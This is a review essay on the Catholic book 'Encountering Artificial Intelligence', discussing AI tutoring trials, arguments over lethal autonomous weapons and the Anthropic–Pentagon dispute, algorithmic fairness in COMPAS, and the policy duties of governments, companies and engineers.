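"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" describes school as the first place outside the family where children learn to live with other people. It quotes Pope Francis's remark that education is "not a parking lot" and calls for education to form the whole person, including character. AI could fit lessons to each student, which good teachers have always tried to do. But children who each follow their own program on their own device can end up barely interacting, even in the same classroom.

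They therefore distinguish two kinds of learning. AI can help with rule-based tasks, such as practicing arithmetic, memorizing vocabulary or correcting grammar, and it may save teachers time to spend with students. But students need a teacher to learn interpretation, personal writing and virtue. Software can flag a misspelled word in a student's essay on *Hamlet*, while a teacher can notice that her point about revenge answers something a classmate said last week and ask the two of them to discuss it. The authors also object that most educational software rewards each right answer like a game, which may weaken the habit of sustained attention.

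Schools also have to keep replacing devices and software, and the money they spend on these goes to large companies, while a teacher's salary tends to stay in the community. The authors expect poorer students to be taught more by machines and less by people, and they note that technology executives often choose schools with little technology for their own children. They give less attention to poor students who have no tutor and might reasonably prefer an AI tutor to none.

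In the main example in "Encountering Artificial Intelligence", teachers tell a school district that they have too many students per adult and need more classroom aides. The district freezes hiring and buys computers and tablets. The authors consider this a failure of subsidiarity. The teachers know their classrooms best but cannot fund new positions. The district can, but it spends its money on a problem that nobody reported. A class of 30 students stays the same size, and the students now spend more of the day looking at screens.

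Subsidiarity does not oblige the district to grant every request. The district may have no money for permanent salaries, or another school may need aides more. In either case, it should explain this and ask the teachers what else would help. If they chose tablets, the purchase would respect subsidiarity, though it could still leave the students with too little human attention.

### Two trials of AI tutors

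In a trial at Harvard, students learned more from an AI tutor than in a good class. Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, studied 194 physics students over two lessons. For the first lesson, half worked at home with the tutor while the others attended a class built around group problem-solving, and for the second they swapped. Students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and most took less time. The course's teachers had designed the tutor to go one step at a time and supplied it with correct solutions.

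In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes totaling nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school to practice mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced with only books and notes, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as the books-and-notes group.

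Both trials involved rule-bound subjects, where the authors expect AI to help, yet one of the three tools did harm. The results depended on whether the student still had to do the thinking. The authors insist that a learner must always be an active participant, and this principle predicts the results better than their division between kinds of learning. *Antiqua et Nova* comes closer to the trials' findings when it criticizes programs that simply provide answers instead of leading students to find them.

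The Harvard result is harder for the authors to accept, because the AI beat a class in which students worked with each other and their teachers. They could reply that two short lessons and a physics test cannot measure friendship or character. That is true, but they would still have to accept that a school which protects encounter may sometimes teach physics less efficiently.

### What the authors ask of Catholic institutions

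Gaudet and his co-authors want every school to teach children the basics of how technology works and its risks. They ask Catholic schools and universities to go further and hold serious discussions among their staff about how AI affects their daily work. They also want catechesis (religious instruction) to cover the use of digital technology alongside other moral questions, and parishes to hold sessions for adults, for which they offer their book as a resource.

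Gaudet and his co-authors also ask pastors to help people judge which technologies are bad for them in particular. The Church has long advised people to avoid the "near occasion of sin", meaning situations in which they are likely to do wrong. Someone who always feels partisan rage when reading a certain blog should stop reading it, and someone who loses whole evenings to a game site might limit his time there. Because people have different weaknesses, a general list of approved apps would not be enough.

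*Magnifica Humanitas* gives this program more authority. Leo XIV signed the encyclical on May 15, 2026, which was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Assumptionists, a religious order, point out that it gives special attention to education, communication and work. It calls for an "educational alliance for the digital age" to form people who can think freely, use good judgment and love.

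The University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana, has already started something similar. In 2025 it introduced DELTA, which stands for dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency, as a framework for thinking about AI. Lilly Endowment, a foundation that supports religious causes, then gave the university $50.8 million to build a network of educators, pastors and others around the framework. The project also involves other Christian churches, so the book is at most one influence on it.

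## Autonomous weapons and the duties of governments and engineers

Gaudet and colleagues begin their discussion of war with Pope Francis, who came close to rejecting war altogether. In his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, he wrote that the risks of war will probably always outweigh its supposed benefits, and that it is now very hard to invoke the old criteria for a "just war". These cover when a state may fight and how its forces must behave. For example, soldiers must spare civilians and keep harm in proportion to the military aim. Gaudet and colleagues share Francis's wish for peace, but much of their case against autonomous weapons relies on the criteria he doubted. Other Catholics hold to those criteria more firmly. New Oxford Review's *‘Target’ or Man?* insists that self-defense remains a right and that the pressing question is how to fight without removing the human moral agent.

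Gaudet's work on war began long before his work on AI. His curriculum vitae (Gaudet, 2023) lists five years as a U.S. Navy officer, articles on postwar Kosovo, a 2015 dissertation on the ethics of military combat, and a graduate course on just war and pacifism. In 2021 he spoke about autonomous weapons and just war at a UNESCO research center in Slovenia.

### Four arguments against autonomous weapons

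Military writers classify weapons by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the machine needs approval before it fires. With a human "on the loop", it can fire by itself, but a person watching can override it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody approves the shot or can override it. Most weapons in use when "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" was written kept a person in or on the loop, but the book describes armies and manufacturers moving toward more automation. A weapon with a person only on the loop is already autonomous in the usual sense, since nobody approves each attack.

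"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" argues that telling fighters from civilians takes empathy. It quotes the theologian Matthew Shadle, who says that a soldier has to interpret other people's motives, which requires both self-consciousness and empathy. A man running toward a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing from something behind him, and a soldier who has felt terror herself may recognize it in him.

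The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could behave better in war than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target, and it feels no panic or desire for revenge. Catholic Review notes that supporters of autonomous weapons hope to prevent another My Lai, the 1968 massacre of Vietnamese villagers by American soldiers. Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres go further and argue that sufficiently advanced autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war.

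If the argument from empathy is about accuracy, Arkin has the stronger case, at least in the long run. Software might learn to tell fighters from civilians without feeling anything, and "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" accepts that machines could perform arbitrarily well. But empathy also leads soldiers to spare people they could lawfully kill, such as an enemy washing in a river. An army of machines that only followed the law might commit fewer massacres, but it would not show this kind of mercy.

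The second argument, which draws on Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, is that applying the law of war requires prudence. Tomasi, who represented the Holy See at the UN in Geneva, pointed out that the law has gaps, vague terms and conflicting rules, and that people use their experience to deal with them. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge that carries both ammunition trucks and ambulances. The law forbids excessive harm to civilians but does not specify how many deaths are excessive.

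In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula replies that well-designed and properly controlled weapons can improve compliance with the law, so a ban would be counterproductive. A commander can also use prudence in advance, for instance by limiting a weapon to warships in one stretch of sea for one hour. This works as long as the situation stays as she expects. In a city, the situation may change within minutes, so the argument from prudence against autonomous weapons is much stronger there.

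The third argument concerns accountability. Suppose an autonomous drone attacks a wedding. The soldier who launched it did not choose the target, his commander relied on successful tests, and the programmer could not have foreseen this situation. A law could still make the commander or the state liable, which would help the victims' families, but nobody would have decided to kill these people. Dombrovszki objects that critics apply a double standard, because similar problems arise with other AI, such as self-driving cars. But carmakers try to prevent deaths, whereas these weapons are for killing, so it seems reasonable to ask more of their users.

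Finally, "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" raises the concern that a country whose own soldiers face almost no danger will go to war more easily. Latiff adds that leaders' fascination with new weapons often skews their judgment. Better machines worsen the problem by making war look even less dangerous to the side that has them. Many autonomous weapons are also inexpensive, so they could spread to any state or armed group.

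Some of these arguments also apply to remotely piloted drones. The argument about cheap war applies in full. The argument from empathy applies in part, because "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" stresses the moral power of a person who is physically present, and a drone pilot sees the target only on a screen. The arguments from prudence and accountability do not apply, because the pilot chooses each target and can answer for it.

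*Encountering Artificial Intelligence* does not call for a ban on piloted drones, and the philosopher Bradley Strawser has defended them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) explains his argument that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. This argument is compatible with Gaudet and his co-authors' worry that safer wars will lead states to start unjust ones. But if piloted drones are acceptable, any objection specific to autonomous weapons has to rest mainly on prudence and accountability.

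"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" concludes in chapter 8 that lethal autonomous weapons should not be developed. It argues that algorithms make too many mistakes because they cannot grasp individual circumstances, so a person should always be closely involved in life-and-death decisions. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour would hardly meet that standard, even though she is formally in the loop. A ban on development would also be hard to enforce, because a software change may be enough to make a drone that waits for approval attack without it.

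*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, also warns that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, and it repeats Pope Francis's view that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being.

### The UN talks and the Anthropic dispute

Governments have not agreed to a ban. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and reached only a minimal consensus, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

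The convention works by consensus, however, and Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which might not be legally binding. Countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as they did for land mines in 1997, but it would not bind states that refused to sign.

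Without a treaty, some limits depend on the companies that supply the AI. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the U.S. Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

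The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026, federal judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government wanted to make a public example of the company for criticizing it. On September 25, an appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. In October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which Morse expects the full court to grant (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

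In March 2026, fourteen scholars calling themselves the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Brian Green, who contributed to the book, was one of the brief's four main writers. Gaudet did not sign it.

The scholars went further than Anthropic, which had objected that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. They argued that a just act of war requires a particular human judgment that the force is proportionate and that civilians are protected. On this view, using even a perfectly reliable autonomous weapon would be wrong. This position is clearer than the one in chapter 8, because better technology cannot undermine it. But if people made more mistakes than machines, the scholars would have to accept some civilian deaths that machines would have avoided. An army could prevent some of these deaths by letting software block a soldier's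 shot but never order one.

Gaudet and his co-authors accept many uses of AI in conflicts. AI could analyze satellite images to predict droughts and famines that might lead to war, help speakers of different dialects communicate, and estimate how many refugees a crisis will produce. Autonomous drones could clear mines or bring supplies to trapped civilians.

In chapter 7, "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" approves of using AI to verify the refugee status of asylum seekers, which is harder to accept than the other uses it lists. Chapter 8 cites Francis's advice not to entrust a decision about an asylum seeker to an algorithm. These positions are consistent if the software only checks evidence and an official decides. But suppose a program reports that a woman's dialect does not match the village she says she fled. Unless the official has the time and authority to question that result,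 the program has in effect decided her case.

### Rule by algorithm

"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" extends the same worry to government in general. It objects to "algocracy", in which algorithms rather than the people hold ultimate power, even if it would make people better off. The book explains this objection with an example from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. A large employer closes its plant without consulting the city, and the citizens stay angry even when they hear about possible compensation, because they had no say in a decision that changed their lives.

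"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" draws a deeper reason from Aristotle, who wrote that only human beings have *logos*, roughly speech or reason, which lets them discuss what is just. A government that simply informed people of an algorithm's results would leave them no use for this ability, much as an absolute monarchy would.

This is a good objection to handing over ultimate power, but it does not rule out every automatic decision. If a legislature passes a tax formula for computers to apply and can repeal it the following year, the people still rule. "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" replies that algorithms introduced as advisers easily replace the people they advise. A caseworker with sixty files to finish by evening may accept whatever score the computer gives.

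Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. Citing a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, they say Black people were more than twice as likely as white people to get a falsely high risk score and half as likely to get a falsely low one.

Both figures are slightly exaggerated. ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, just under twice the rate for white defendants (23.5%). Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" also describes the scores as part of parole hearings, whereas ProPublica studied people arrested in one Florida county.

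The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" says in a footnote that this dispute merely confirms how hard it is to keep such programs unbiased. But the two sides used different definitions of fairness, and a program usually cannot satisfy both.

Suppose a program is equally reliable for two groups of 100 people. In each group, 60% of those it rates high-risk reoffend, and 20% of those it rates low-risk do. If 50 people in the first group reoffend, the program must have rated 75 of them high-risk, including 30 of the 50 who don't reoffend. If 30 people in the second group reoffend, it must have rated 25 high-risk, including 10 of the 70 who don't. Someone who won't reoffend therefore has a 60% chance of a high-risk rating in the first group and a 14% chance in the second. Whenever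 groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program will be unequal by at least one of these measures, so someone has to choose which unfairness matters more. This supports the book's case against algocracy, because citizens should be debating that choice.

### What the authors ask of governments

The authors want governments to regulate how companies make and use AI, because competition pushes companies to release systems before testing them properly and to manipulate people into staying online. They think laws protect rights better than voluntary agreements do.

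"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" also says governments should control their own use of AI. Before an agency adopts a program, it should ask whether the training data was biased, whether the people in the data resemble those the program will judge, what those people think of the plan, and how the program will interact with the rest of the system. Afterward it should monitor the results. If problems appear, it should stop using the program until it has fixed the cause.

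"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" says that governments should not use facial recognition at all, because it could be biased in too many ways. This objection would weaken if the technology became equally accurate for everyone, but the book's concern about surveillance would remain, since a more accurate system would be better at tracking people. The Catholic scholars who supported Anthropic argued that mass surveillance also violates subsidiarity, because it gives a remote authority the power to judge people whose daily lives it does not know.

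Anyone harmed by an important AI decision should have an easy way to appeal to a person. If a fraud detection program wrongly stops someone's benefits and it takes her two months of phone calls to get them back, "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" says the delay itself harms her, and she may give up before then. It adds that agencies often have too few staff to hear appeals and don't let those staff solve problems independently. An agency that automates decisions to save money would therefore have to spend some of the savings on staff.

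The authors would also limit general surveillance and the use of AI to target political advertisements, spread misinformation or draw unfair voting districts. They say that nearly all major politicians and parties have used data analysis to target voters, and they doubt that new rules will work until politicians care more about truth. They also ask governments to support charities, cooperatives and other small institutions, which often cannot afford the data and computing power that large companies have. Cities can act too, they note, and some have banned facial recognition.

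"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" does not propose specific legislation because countries differ so much. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, shows how much a legislature has to specify. It requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It defines those risks partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The law enacts part of what the book recommends, but it does nothing for someone who has lost her benefits because of faulty software.

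### What they ask of companies and engineers

"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" asks companies to stop assuming that efficiency is always good. Speed and scale are good in medicine when they save more lives, but evil in a weapon that kills more people. It also asks companies to start from what people need, especially those in greatest need, and to consider at the design stage how others might misuse a product.

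"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" borrows a goal from Peter Maurin, a founder of the Catholic Worker movement, who wanted a society in which "people find it easier to be good". It also rejects nudging that subverts people's autonomy, which makes this goal harder to apply, because almost any design influences behavior. A messaging app that asks users to read an article before forwarding it seems acceptable, since they can see the request and ignore it, but an app that secretly hides posts to improve users' character does not.

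"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" argues that engineers should speak up about ethical problems even if nobody rewards them for it, and should resign if their employer forces them to help build evil technologies. This is a lot to ask of a junior programmer with a family to support, and resigning may leave the project to less scrupulous people. The book therefore asks companies to respect their employees' consciences. California's SB 53 gives some legal protection to employees who report catastrophic dangers, mainly those whose job is to manage such risks.

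Gaudet and his co-authors state that AI presents an existential threat to humanity. Like the philosopher Hans Jonas, they hold that leaders must protect human existence itself, and they quote Benedict XVI, who said that the Church must "above all protect mankind from self-destruction". They do not explain how AI might cause such a catastrophe, or how much risk a company may accept.

"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" lastly demands that developers eventually give their technology openly to all. It bases this on the Catholic teaching that God meant the goods of the earth for everyone, and points out that even patents expire. Open release would also help the small institutions it says should be protected. But a company that publishes a powerful model cannot take it back, and other people can remove its safeguards. The book's concern about cheap weapons spreading to any armed group also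 applies to these models.

"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" does not discuss this conflict, though the words "above all" suggest which duty should come first. A company can postpone a release and reconsider later, but it cannot undo one. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the company should keep it closed and share its benefits in other ways, such as publishing the medical discoveries it makes or giving schools and clinics free access. Most software is much less dangerous, so the book's demand for openness is easier to defend there.
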